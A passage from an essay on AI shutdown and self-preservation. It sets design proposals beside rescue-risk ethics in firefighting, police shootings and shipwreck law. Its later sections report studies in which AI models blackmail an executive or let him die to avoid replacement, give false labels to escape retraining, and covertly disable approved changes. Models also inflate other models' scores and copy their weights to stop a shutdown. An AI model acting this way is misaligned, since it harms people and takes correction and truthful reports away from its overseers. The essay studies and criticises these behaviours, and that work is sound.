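| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores how resisting changes the chances of early and late shutdown, and compares the results for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property *neutrality*. The agent won't give up anything to make early or late shutdown more likely.

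To get neutrality from the training, Thornley also assumes that a competent agent won't spend resources to influence which of several outcomes occurs when it has no preference among them. He compares the agent to a customer who gets a free ice cream in a flavour chosen by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't pay the seller a dollar to make pistachio more likely. An agent that did the equivalent would be wasting its user's money, so ordinary training should discourage this.

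A neutral agent can still protect itself from accidents without protecting itself from its controllers. Thornley defines shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at step five whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road at once, it has an even chance of doing four units of work or none, for an average of two. If it waits for a gap, it is certain to do three, so it waits.

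Neutrality doesn't rule out resistance that requires no sacrifice. A neutral agent might also build a second machine in advance to resist shutdown on its behalf if the agent's prospects turned out to be good. Thornley replies that such preparations usually require some sacrifice, which counts against them, and that a neutral agent would choose the method requiring the least sacrifice. People are likely to notice that method, because the agent won't give anything up for secrecy in order to avoid being shut down early.

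A neutral agent also has no reason to reconnect a broken stop command just to make shutdown more likely, because that would mean working to change when it is shut down. Its developers would have to make such repairs part of its job. So an agent could meet Thornley's three requirements without meeting all four conditions for corrigibility.

### Agents whose goal is to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest making shutdown an agent's only final goal. An agent with this goal and no obstacles to shutdown would be useless. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design of this kind as one that shuts down immediately if it can. Goldstein and Robinson would therefore put obstacles between the agent and its off switch, and remove them after it had done useful work.

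The obstacles can also serve as trip wires. If a developer worries that an agent will learn to hack, the developer could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled code-breaker could open, and promise the agent access in return for completed tasks. An agent that can't hack has to do the work to reach the button, but one that learns to hack will open the safe and switch itself off, which also warns the developer that it has the skill.

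Goldstein and Robinson claim another advantage of giving an agent the goal of shutting down. An agent that has made the thousand paperclips it was asked for might keep counting them, or make more in case it had miscounted, and use up ever more resources. An agent that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure it succeeded.

The obvious danger is that an agent with this goal will misbehave to make people switch it off. It might corrupt the customer records because that was the quickest way to get the engineer to stop it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the problem is less serious than it seems, partly because people who see an agent trying to overpower them can let it shut down. This helps if they notice in time, but it doesn't restore records the agent has already corrupted.

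They acknowledge that training could also instil the wrong goal. An agent might learn to value pressing the shutdown button instead of shutting down, and then disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. An agent that learned to seek only temporary shutdown might set up defences against anyone permanently disabling it while it was off, even though the goal of shutdown was meant to prevent self-preservation.

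### What the designs cost

Thorstad objects that some of these designs impose a high *safety tax*, meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. He argues this in detail only against Thornley's agents, using experiments from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026).

In one experiment, agents learned to collect coins in small grid-shaped worlds. In one of these worlds, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that delays shutdown by one step. The best short run collects a coin worth 2, and the best long run collects one worth 4. During training, an agent played each world 32 times and earned less for the same coins the more it repeated a run length. This teaches it to vary the length while still collecting the best coin for each. A perfectly trained agent therefore presses the button half the time and collects 3 on average, while an ordinary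 agent always presses it and collects 4. If the larger coin were worth 400, the averages would be 201 and 400.

Thorstad compares such an agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. He ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as possible in a run of each length but ignores that it could choose the better length.

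Thornley's theory offers a partial answer. Capable agents in the real world are never certain how long they will run, and under that uncertainty a neutral agent acts as if it couldn't affect when it is shut down, rather than picking a length at random. It can still invest, for example by giving up $1 now for $3 later, as long as early shutdown is unlikely. It won't use resources to extend its own run, but its principal may prefer to make that decision anyway, as OpenAI's timer allows. However, the agent has no reason of its own to mention that ten more minutes would finish the job, so developers would have to require progress reports.

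Indifference to shutdown also makes an agent reckless, and this cost is harder to dismiss. Thornley gives an example himself, in which an agent cares only about its user's bank balance and can either work or steal:

| Choice | Gain if shut down early | Gain if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 1% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 99% | $3 |

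The neutral agent steals because stealing brings in a dollar more in either case, even though the theft will almost certainly get it shut down and cost the user $97 on average. The same reasoning led the paperclip agent to allow its own shutdown.

Thornley points out that if an agent steals but doesn't resist shutdown, people can shut it down and retrain it to avoid crime. In his view, developers need to get only neutrality right at the first attempt, and can then correct everything else by trial and error. That is an advantage over an agent that both steals and resists, but it depends on somebody noticing the theft and on people being able to recover from the early mistakes.

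Thornley also considers an argument much like Thorstad's, about a driver who refuses to pay $10 to protect his parked car because he will be $10 better off whether or not someone smashes the windscreen. Thornley replies that the driver is mistaken because he would rather pay and keep his windscreen, whereas a neutral agent has no such preference about when it is shut down. This shows that the agent isn't inconsistent, but it doesn't help the user, who would rather have $100 than $3.

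In new grid worlds, the agents trained by Cullen and colleagues scored 11% or 18% higher than ordinary agents, depending on the training method, and learned about as quickly. But the score measures how well an agent does for the run length it has chosen, so it leaves out the loss that concerns Thorstad. *Towards shutdownable agents* acknowledges that this score differs from ordinary usefulness, which it leaves to future experiments.

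There is better evidence that the training reduces attempts to delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 written choices unlike those in training. In each, the model could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every run length. Training reduced Qwen's average probability of doing so from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could gain time by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%, a large improvement but still far too high a rate for a safety measure.

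Llama also overgeneralized what it learned. It became less likely to delay shutdown even when delaying would have improved its score for every run length, although a properly neutral agent would delay in that case. This unintended loss of performance adds to the one Thorstad describes.

Intervening in a model as it runs has achieved less so far. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) adjusted a very small model's internal activity whenever it seemed about to choose to keep running. In new tests, this changed the model's answer in two of 96 shutdown scenarios, and in each only when the two options were listed in a particular order.

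Thorstad wants developers to find out how strongly agents resist shutdown, and why, before they accept the drawbacks of a remedy. Those drawbacks will also depend on the agent's job. A company that sets its agent's hours and checks each batch of records would lose little if the agent didn't care about running longer. It could lose a lot by letting such an agent manage its investments for ten years, because the agent would have no reason to avoid conduct likely to get it shut down in the first week.

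## How much risk a rescue is worth

An agent that places no value on staying in operation may steal a dollar for its user and get itself shut down. Rescuers can make the opposite mistake by protecting themselves so carefully that people they could have saved die. Fire services try to avoid both mistakes by letting crews take more risk when they could save more.

### Savable lives and savable property

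*Why Risk Management Matters* (2025), a B Shifter podcast episode, sums up a firefighting rule as risking a lot to save lives, a little for property, and nothing for what is already lost. Firefighters usually credit the rule to Alan Brunacini, who led the fire department in Phoenix, Arizona, for nearly three decades. Phoenix crews still work under a version of it, set out in the City of Phoenix's *Risk Management and Safety* (2018). They may take great risks only "in a calculated manner", which means with a commander in place, proper equipment, working radios and a system for tracking who is inside.

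The International Association of Fire Chiefs has similar rules. Before a dangerous search, the commander and the crew must both consider whether anyone could still be alive in the conditions they see. If nobody could be alive and the building can't be saved, they shouldn't go in.

The chiefs and the Phoenix department don't give numbers, but invented ones show how the rule works. Suppose two firefighters each face a 1% risk of death and together have a 30% chance of saving one person. Over a hundred such fires, on average, 30 people would be saved and two firefighters would die.

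Suppose someone climbs into a gas-filled tank without an air supply, with a 5% chance of saving the worker inside and a 50% chance of dying. The expected gain is 0.05 lives and the expected loss is 0.5, so a hundred such attempts would on average save five people and kill fifty. If two rescuers with their own air arrive ten minutes later, the worker's chance might have halved to 2.5%, but each rescuer's risk might be only 0.5%. The expected gain is then 0.025 lives and the expected loss is 0.01, so the second attempt is worth making even though the worker will probably die.

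A rescuer's death can also lead to more deaths later. If, for every firefighter who dies, one more person dies because the station is short-handed until a replacement finishes training, then each firefighter's death counts as two deaths.

| Invented case | Expected lives saved | Expected rescuer deaths | Total expected loss, with later deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire, two firefighters at 1% risk each | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
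| House fire, two firefighters at 10% risk each | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Tank, one firefighter without an air supply | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Tank, two firefighters with air, after a delay | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The later deaths change the answer only in the second case, where the risk was already high. In the first, the crew should stay outside only if each firefighter's death would lead to more than 14 further deaths. The count should include only rescues that nobody else would carry out. A firefighter may help at twenty more rescues in her career, but if her colleagues would have managed nineteen of them without her, her death results in one further death.

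Few commanders could put a number on any of these chances during a house fire. The City of Phoenix gives them three questions to answer instead. Is it reasonable to believe that there is someone inside who can be saved? Could a person survive in any part of the building? Can the crew make the rescue and "survive to complete it"?

The answers can change within minutes. Gary Morris, the retired chief who led the team that wrote the association's rules, cites laboratory tests in which some lightweight floors collapsed without warning six and a half minutes after flames reached them, when a crew might be just entering. The fire chiefs therefore require firefighters to keep reassessing the danger and to retreat before it can harm them. The commander should consider fighting the fire from outside if a first search is complete, nobody is left to save and the fire is still growing.

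Morris also writes that no building is worth a firefighter's life. The rule still allows a little risk to save property, although Morris's statement, taken literally, would forbid crews to enter a burning building for that purpose, since every entry carries some risk. Builders similarly accept that putting up a tower might kill someone, although nobody would trade a worker's life for it.

The rule for saving lives does not depend only on how many people survive. If one firefighter could save two strangers but would certainly die doing so, ordering her in would save more lives than it lost. No fire service would give that order, because she also has a claim to her own life.

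### Manchester, 2017

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena, as a concert ended. Firefighters took more than two hours to get there. Peter O'Reilly, then the chief fire officer, later said they could and should have been there within four minutes, according to ITV News' *Manchester Arena Inquiry* (2021). The public Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by retired judge Sir John Saunders, reconstructed the night almost minute by minute.

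| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:31 | Police receive the first emergency call |
| 22:32 | The first police officer enters the City Room |
| 22:40 | A fire officer sends crews to Philips Park fire station |
| 22:43 | Armed police make a quick check of the City Room |
| 22:47 | The police commander at the scene enters the City Room |
| 22:54 | The first fire engine reaches Philips Park |
| 23:39 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room |
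| 00:36 | The first fire engine reaches the scene |

Andy Berry, a station manager on call at home, chose Philips Park. He followed the ordinary practice of gathering crews at a safe distance, and rejected a police inspector's suggestion of a car park near the Arena. The Independent's *Mobilising miles from scene ‘led to fire crews arriving two hours later’* reports that Philips Park was three miles away and engines from the central fire station passed ambulances heading the other way. He had assumed that terrorists were roaming the area and attacking people. Saunders found that Berry was in an "information vacuum" and overestimated the danger.

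People at the scene had a better understanding of the danger. Many unarmed police officers were working in the City Room, and their commander thought it was safe enough for other rescuers, as did the armed officers and the only paramedic there in the first 44 minutes. Nobody from any of the emergency services asked the police commander for his opinion.

The firefighters had stretchers and were trained to move injured people. Without the firefighters, police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried casualties down stairs on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. The first fire engine arrived 57 minutes after the last living casualty had left the City Room.

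The firefighters Saunders heard from were angry, and ashamed that they had missed the rescue. He rejected the suggestion that the crews were afraid. The commanders were all willing to risk their own safety, but some were too reluctant to risk other people's. The B Shifter hosts likewise say that as firefighters rise through the ranks, they go from accepting risk for themselves to being responsible for others. A commander who loses a firefighter has to answer for it, while deaths caused by delay are harder to trace to anyone.

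Other senior fire officers could have intervened but were slow to do so. Saunders called this an "aversion not to danger but to stepping outside of their role". The police duty officer was hard to reach by phone, and fire control staff failed to act on signs that the fire service was doing something different from the police and ambulance services.

Saunders concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the emergency response as a whole had been better. There was a remote possibility that eight-year-old Saffie-Rose Roussos could have been saved, and none for the other twenty. The fire service accepted the criticism, and *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* called the service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective".

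A commander can apply the rule of proportion correctly and still get the wrong answer if his estimate of the danger is wrong. Suppose ten firefighters have a 50% chance of saving one life, and each has a 20% chance of being killed if gunmen are nearby. A commander who thinks there is a 50% chance of gunmen expects 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 death, twice the 0.5 lives he expects to save, so he holds the crew back. If a call to the police inside persuades him that the chance of gunmen is only 1%, the expected deaths fall to 0.02 and he sends the crew in. He should make that call before deciding to stay away.

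### From waiting to immediate entry

Until the late 1990s, American police forces generally trained patrol officers to surround a building with a gunman inside, contain him and wait for a specialist team. Waiting often helps when the gunman has barricaded himself in or taken hostages, because he may tire or negotiators may persuade him to come out.

Securing the outside of a building works badly against someone who is already shooting people inside. In April 1999, two students at Columbine High School in Colorado killed 12 fellow students and a teacher, Dave Sanders. Officers followed their training and secured the outside of the school. Sanders bled to death in a classroom hours after he was shot.

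After Columbine, trainers began teaching the first few officers to form a team and go straight towards the gunfire. Many forces now expect even a lone officer to go in. Most such attacks end within minutes, often before a second patrol car could arrive.

This reverses the "scene safe" rule that ambulance crews follow, because the police have nobody to wait for. Their arrival can also make everyone else safer, since a gunman who has to deal with an officer has less chance to shoot children. A rescuer who enters a tank of bad air, by contrast, does not improve the air.

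### Uvalde, 2022

On 24 May 2022 an 18-year-old gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The first officers inside approached the classrooms within minutes but fell back when he fired at them. Commanders then treated him as a barricaded suspect, the kind of case in which police are meant to wait. Voice of America reported that officers waited in a hallway for more than an hour while students in the classrooms made panicked emergency calls. Police killed the gunman 77 minutes after the first officers arrived, according to American School & University's *Uvalde Review* (2024).

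The US Justice Department judged the response by the newer standard. Its reviewers, quoted in AllSides' *Uvalde shooting report sharply critical of police response, leaders* (2024), said the "most significant failure" was that officers did not immediately recognise an active shooter and "push forward immediately and continuously toward the threat". They thought the officers already had sufficient equipment to do this.

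The gunfire and the calls for help both suggested that some people could still be saved. The officers waiting in the hallway faced a serious risk if they went in, since the gunman had a rifle and had already shot at them. But that danger was part of their job, and the rule accepts the highest risk in a case like this. Waiting also made the rescue less valuable, because the wounded were losing blood.

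The review was not a criminal investigation, as PBS News noted in *Read the Justice Department's full report on the Uvalde school shooting* (2024). Texas prosecutors charged only two of the nearly 400 officers who went to the school.

### The officers on trial

One was Adrian Gonzales, a school police officer and the first officer to reach the school. He arrived while the gunman was still outside, according to KSL's *Jury clears former Uvalde police officer of child endangerment or abandonment charges*. Prosecutors charged him with 29 counts of abandoning or endangering a child. They argued that a teacher told him where the gunman was heading before the gunman reached the classrooms, and that Gonzales failed to act in the first two minutes of the attack (ASIS International, *Former Uvalde School Police Officer Acquitted of Charges in 2022 Mass Shooting*). They also said he had a duty to "go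 to the shots" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Former Uvalde school police officer acquitted on child endangerment charges*, 2026).

His lawyers replied that he had acted bravely by entering the building early, according to American School & University's *Jury acquits former Uvalde (Texas) school police officer*. In January 2026, the jury acquitted him on every count after deliberating for more than seven hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the other officer, Pete Arredondo, the school district's former police chief, had pleaded not guilty and was then still awaiting trial.

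In 2023, a Florida jury acquitted Scot Peterson, the sheriff's deputy on duty at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland when a gunman killed 17 people there in 2018. Peterson took cover outside and did not enter the building where the shooting was. He said echoes had kept him from telling where the shots came from. The sheriff's written policy said deputies "may" go in, which left the choice to them.

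The two acquittals don't show that either man did the right thing. Each jury had to decide whether prosecutors had proved a crime against children beyond reasonable doubt, which is much harder than showing that an officer fell short of his training. The verdicts do suggest that criminal law is a poor way to enforce the duty to go in, at least under statutes written mainly for parents and other carers.

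### What can be said for those who waited

Readers of the inquiry report know that the Manchester bomber had acted alone in the City Room and was dead, but Berry didn't. His fear of further attackers wasn't foolish. At 22:47 the police duty officer had declared Operation Plato, the response plan for a terrorist gun attack, although he failed to tell the other services. It would be unfair to condemn Berry because there turned out to be no gunmen, or to praise an officer who ran into a building on a guess and was lucky.

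But the main criticism of the fire service at Manchester doesn't depend on hindsight, because people in the room that night had the information. Ignorance excuses a bad estimate only for as long as it takes to ask someone, and the fire service's ignorance lasted two hours.

The same allowance helps Gonzales more. Police took 77 minutes to end the attack, but prosecutors focused on the first two, in which he had to find the gunman and decide what to do. Most of the delay came later, when hundreds of other officers were present and people senior to him were giving instructions.

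Officers can also say that they were following orders. That is a good defence for the firefighters at Philips Park, for the same reason that a crew should leave a burning building when ordered to. Those who had the authority to change the order but waited for someone else to do it have much less of an excuse. Saunders wanted senior officers to check what their subordinates had done, and the emergency services to assess risk jointly, so that one mistaken officer could not hold back an entire service.

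At a school shooting, the defence is weaker even for junior officers, because they are trained to go in without waiting for permission. Uvalde's officers had a general rule to enter, but their commanders were waiting. Police forces that want officers to follow the general rule have to say plainly that it overrides a commander's decision to wait.

### The same sum for an AI agent

The strongest reason for a commander to hold back a crew is that a death can't be undone. An operator can often undo the loss of an AI agent by restarting it from a saved copy. If the agent has no welfare of its own, its loss matters only as much as the money and work needed to replace it, plus any harm done while it is out of action.

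Suppose an agent is copying customer records from a failing server that it also runs on. It can shut down cleanly now, or spend five more minutes copying the last batch, which exists nowhere else. In this invented example, staying gives it a 40% chance of saving records worth $10,000 and a 50% chance of being destroyed when the server fails. Replacing the agent would cost $50, mostly for an engineer's time.

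The expected benefit of staying is 0.4 × $10,000 = $4,000. The expected loss is 0.5 × $50 = $25, so the agent should stay. It is as likely to be destroyed as the person who climbed into the tank without air was to die, but the risk hardly matters because only $50 would be lost.

The answer changes if something that exists nowhere else would be lost too. Suppose the agent has spent the night correcting errors in the records, and the only list of its corrections is in its working memory. A clean shutdown would save the list, but a crash would destroy it, and reconstructing it would cost $20,000 in staff time. The expected loss from staying is now about $10,000, more than twice the expected benefit.

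| What a crash would destroy | Expected benefit of staying | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with a saved copy | $4,000 | $25 | Stay and copy |
| The agent and the only list of corrections | $4,000 | $10,025 | Shut down cleanly |
| The agent, after it has sent the list elsewhere | $4,000 | $25 | Stay and copy |

The third row is usually the best option. The agent can send the list to another machine in a few seconds, and then its own survival is again worth about $50. A surgeon can't save a copy of her skill, but the valuable thing an agent holds is usually a file. People can protect that file without protecting the agent, even when it is the only copy of a clinic's notes.

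Some agents are harder to replace than others. If an agent routes emergency calls, someone could die because of a two-minute restart, so the operator might keep a second copy running. But a software fault that crashes one copy may crash them all, so the operator can't count on a replacement. An agent may also have learned a great deal about a project over several weeks without saving it in a form a new copy could use.

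The operator can find out most of this beforehand by restarting the agent on a quiet day and seeing what is missing. That is better than relying on the agent's own estimate in an emergency, because an agent that overrates its importance would hold back from useful work or treat an order to stop as a disaster. If an engineer orders the agent to stop before it has saved the list of corrections, it can warn her about the $20,000, but she decides whether it stops.

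## Harming or deceiving others in order to survive

A fire commander may decide to keep her crew outside after weighing the danger of a rescue against the lives it could save. This protects them without hurting anyone else, but some ways of surviving do hurt others. A firefighter may leave a burning house, but he may not push a colleague off the only ladder to get down first. He also may not radio that he is searching the bedrooms when he is standing in the garden, because the commander would then send nobody else to search them.

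### Killing to stay alive

In July 1884 the English yacht Mignonette sank in the South Atlantic, leaving its crew of four in a small open boat. After nearly three weeks with almost no food or water, the captain, Thomas Dudley, killed the 17-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, with the agreement of another sailor, Edwin Stephens. The three remaining men fed on Parker's body until a ship picked them up four days later.

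A jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker was so weak he was likely to have died first. A simple count of lives therefore favours killing him. Yet in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, the England and Wales High Court held unanimously that the killing was murder and that necessity was no defence.

The philosopher and lawyer Francis Bacon had written that a drowning man could push another off a plank to save himself. The judges replied that Bacon cited no authority for this, and that if he meant a man may kill an innocent neighbour to save his own life, it was not the law. A person could kill an attacker in self-defence, but Parker had threatened nobody.

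The judges accepted that people generally have a duty to preserve their own lives, but wrote that a captain's duty to his crew, or a crew's to its passengers, can require them to give up their lives. They also asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" If the law allowed the defence, the person who stood to gain would decide whether a killing was necessary and who should die, as the men in the boat had done when they chose the youngest and weakest.

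The judges admitted that they might not have met the standard they were setting. They left mercy to the Crown, which reduced the death sentences to six months in prison. German law, by contrast, allows for such sympathy through its rule on excuse.

The English judges also discussed an American case. After the ship William Brown sank in 1841, some of the crew forced 12 passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and a jury convicted one sailor of manslaughter. The judges agreed that sailors had no right to save themselves this way, but found it strange that the American court would have let the people in the boat choose victims by ballot. A ballot would have kept the crew from favouring themselves, but innocent people would still have been forced overboard.

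### Leaving people without a warning

Dudley killed someone directly, but a person responsible for others can also commit murder by abandoning them. In April 2014 the ferry Sewol sank off South Korea, killing 304 people, most of them school students. The crew had told passengers to stay where they were. The captain, Lee Joon-seok, never gave an order to evacuate and was among the first to get off.

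South Korea's Supreme Court upheld Lee's life sentence for murder in November 2015. Chief Justice Yang Seung-tae, quoted in *Top court upholds life sentence against Sewol captain*, said that Lee could easily have told the passengers of the danger and reduced the number of deaths, but "fled the ferry without doing so". The newspaper translated the offence as "murder by gross negligence", but in Korean law it was murder by omission, which requires more than carelessness. The court found that Lee had foreseen that passengers could die and had accepted it.

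A fisherman who watched from a distance and didn't help would not have committed this crime. Lee had a duty to the passengers, who were waiting below because his crew had told them to. He could also have ordered them to evacuate before he left, at little risk to himself. His wish to live might have explained a refusal to go back below decks, but it couldn't explain his failure to give that order.

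### Telling others that help is not coming

Yang also criticised Lee because, once safe, he told the Coast Guard nothing about conditions on board. Someone who can no longer help in person can usually still help by reporting what he knows.

Under the international rules on safety at sea, as given in RYA's *SOLAS V regulations*, a ship's master who receives a distress alert may stay away if he is unable to help, or if he considers it unreasonable or unnecessary in the circumstances. He must then record his reason in the ship's log, and the rules call on him to inform the search and rescue service. British regulations add that a master who has said he is coming must report as soon as possible if he changes his mind. A coordinator who thinks a ship is on its way may not send another, so a false promise can do more harm than a refusal. An investigator can later use the log to check whether the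 danger was real.

An AI agent can meet the same standard. If it refuses to keep moving a company's records, it can stop and tell the engineer, who can then give the job to someone else. Pretending to work, or threatening her so that she leaves it running, would take that choice away from her.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI agents would harm people to avoid replacement. Their paper, *Agentic Misalignment*, covered 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. In the best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company could read and send email. It learned from the messages that the company was about to replace it and that the man behind the decision was having an affair, but nobody instructed it to use the affair.

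*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

In a more extreme scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen to survive. The model could cancel the automatic alert that would bring help. When the company both planned to replace the model and had aims that conflicted with the model's goal, most of the models cancelled the alert and let him die. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived".

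Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the samples where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% where it said it was a test. This counts against the theory that the model was merely playing along with what it saw as a test. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model's statement may not reflect what causes its behaviour, and the researchers sorted the samples by what the model said instead of controlling what it believed.

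The models' written reasoning often resembled the defence in the lifeboat case. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from an agent whose assigned goal was to serve American interests. The agent argued that it could not serve them once switched off, and it called blackmail "an ethical gray area". Although it stood to gain from the blackmail, it decided for itself that the high stakes made the harm necessary, and went ahead.

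### What the blackmail results can support

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous tendencies in AI systems. They objected that *Agentic Misalignment* had made harm the only way for a model to keep its goal, so the experiment may have measured problem-solving instead of a drive to survive. Some models also justified their actions by their value to the company. Role-playing or following the instruction to pursue a goal could also explain the results.

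Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. They based this rating on only two studies, and their review covers models available up to mid-2025.

Lynch and colleagues had acknowledged the forced choice themselves, and noted that real workplaces usually offer better options. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show how often an office agent would blackmail anyone. But the models had one harmless option, which was to accept replacement and fail at the task. Dudley and Stephens also had few options, and a limit on harming others matters most when harming them is the only way to survive.

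A model that blackmails a man for the company's sake may not care about its own survival at all. But the blackmail harms him just as much, and an employee could not excuse it by pointing to the firm's profits. The experiments still show that in 2025 several leading models would seriously harm a person to stay in operation, at least under strong pressure.

The pressure came partly from the wording of the prompts. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when they removed language stressing the importance of the goal. The researchers added that businesses hardly ever use such language in their prompts.

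*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case outside the laboratory in which an agent tried to coerce a volunteer who maintained a programming library. After he rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. It was defending its work rather than its existence, but it used the same kind of pressure.

### How newer models score

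Kutasov and colleagues report that newer Claude models rarely or never blackmail anyone in this test, with rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think the older models failed because their safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools, so in an unfamiliar role the models relied on training text about AI, including science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a name other than Claude.

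Kutasov and colleagues compared several remedies on Sonnet 4, using the average rate of harmful behaviour in three tests that tempted the model to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Further training | Rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
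| A larger set of the examples with explanations | About 1% |

A set of conversations about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set worked equally well. In these conversations, the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, so the model wasn't practising for the test. After this training, a model in the blackmail scenario considered blackmail, rejected it, and accepted that the company was entitled to replace the model.

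Sonnet 4.5's low score means less than Opus 4.5's because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like the test. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that Opus 4.5's 0% score applies only to their current tests.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a smaller check on models from several companies, which found no harmful actions in 48 runs. Half the runs used a blackmail scenario, and the other half gave the model a chance to leak files to a competitor. With only 24 blackmail runs, the true blackmail rate could still be as high as about 12%. The scenarios were also already public, so developers could have trained their models not to act harmfully in them.

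More recent models still differ widely in how readily they hurt people, even when nothing threatens the model. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put models in control of a simulated delivery robot. In 21 of 30 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking its way. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone.

### Deception to keep a model unchanged

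Self-preservation includes an agent's efforts to stay unchanged, and the follow-up by Lynch and colleagues found more problems in this area. They asked models to judge another model's behaviour. In each case, a Claude model had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The judge only had to state whether that model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

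The researchers then told the judge that its company would train future models out of any behaviour it marked "no". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the researchers said the company would instead train against behaviour marked "yes", the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The correct answer was the same in both conditions, so the stated consequences must have affected what the judges reported. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning described the training as a change to "future versions of me". Other judges were defending a value they thought Claude models should keep.

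A judge that objected could have declined to answer. When given an explicit option to do so, most Claude judges took it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false answer 26.7% of the time. A developer can see from a refusal that something is wrong, while a false label enters the training data as if it were correct.

Judges from other companies made far fewer such errors, but Lynch and colleagues had deliberately chosen values that Claude models tend to defend. They warn against using the results to rank developers.

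In another of their simulations, agents objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Across 240 runs with 12 models, agents interfered secretly in 12 runs and openly in 88. Gemini 3.1 Pro was responsible for 11 of the 12 secret cases. It disabled the change its team had approved, and in one run it reported that the experiment had succeeded until the project leader asked direct questions.

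Cases where the agent acts openly are less dangerous because the team can reverse what it did. But an agent that blocks the work and admits it still goes further than the Ontario worker who refuses a job, because it interferes with other people's work as well as withholding its own.

### Protecting other models

Agents may also deceive people to save another AI system. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), Potter and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each worked at a fictional AI company, where it assessed another model or managed the files containing that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the tested model did its job faithfully, the company would shut the other model down.

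Nobody asked the agents to protect the other model. They knew only that it existed and how it had behaved towards them. All eight agents still protected it in some runs, by inflating its scores, interfering with the shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Some cheated only when they thought nobody was watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a friendly model in 99.7% of runs. Agents also protected models that had been uncooperative, though less often.

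Some of the criticism of the blackmail tests does not apply to these results. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. The agents could also object openly, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. It refused tasks that would lead to the other model's shutdown, called them unethical, and argued that the model deserved an appeal first.

It is less clear why the models did this. Song's team listed role-playing, imitation of training data, too broad an idea of harm, and a real tendency to preserve other models as possible explanations. The researchers had named the company in their scenario OpenBrain, which is also the name of the developer in *AI 2027*, a widely read story about AI systems escaping human control. The name may have encouraged some models to act out a similar story. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied another model's weights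 when the researchers ran the scenario in software that companies use for their own agents.

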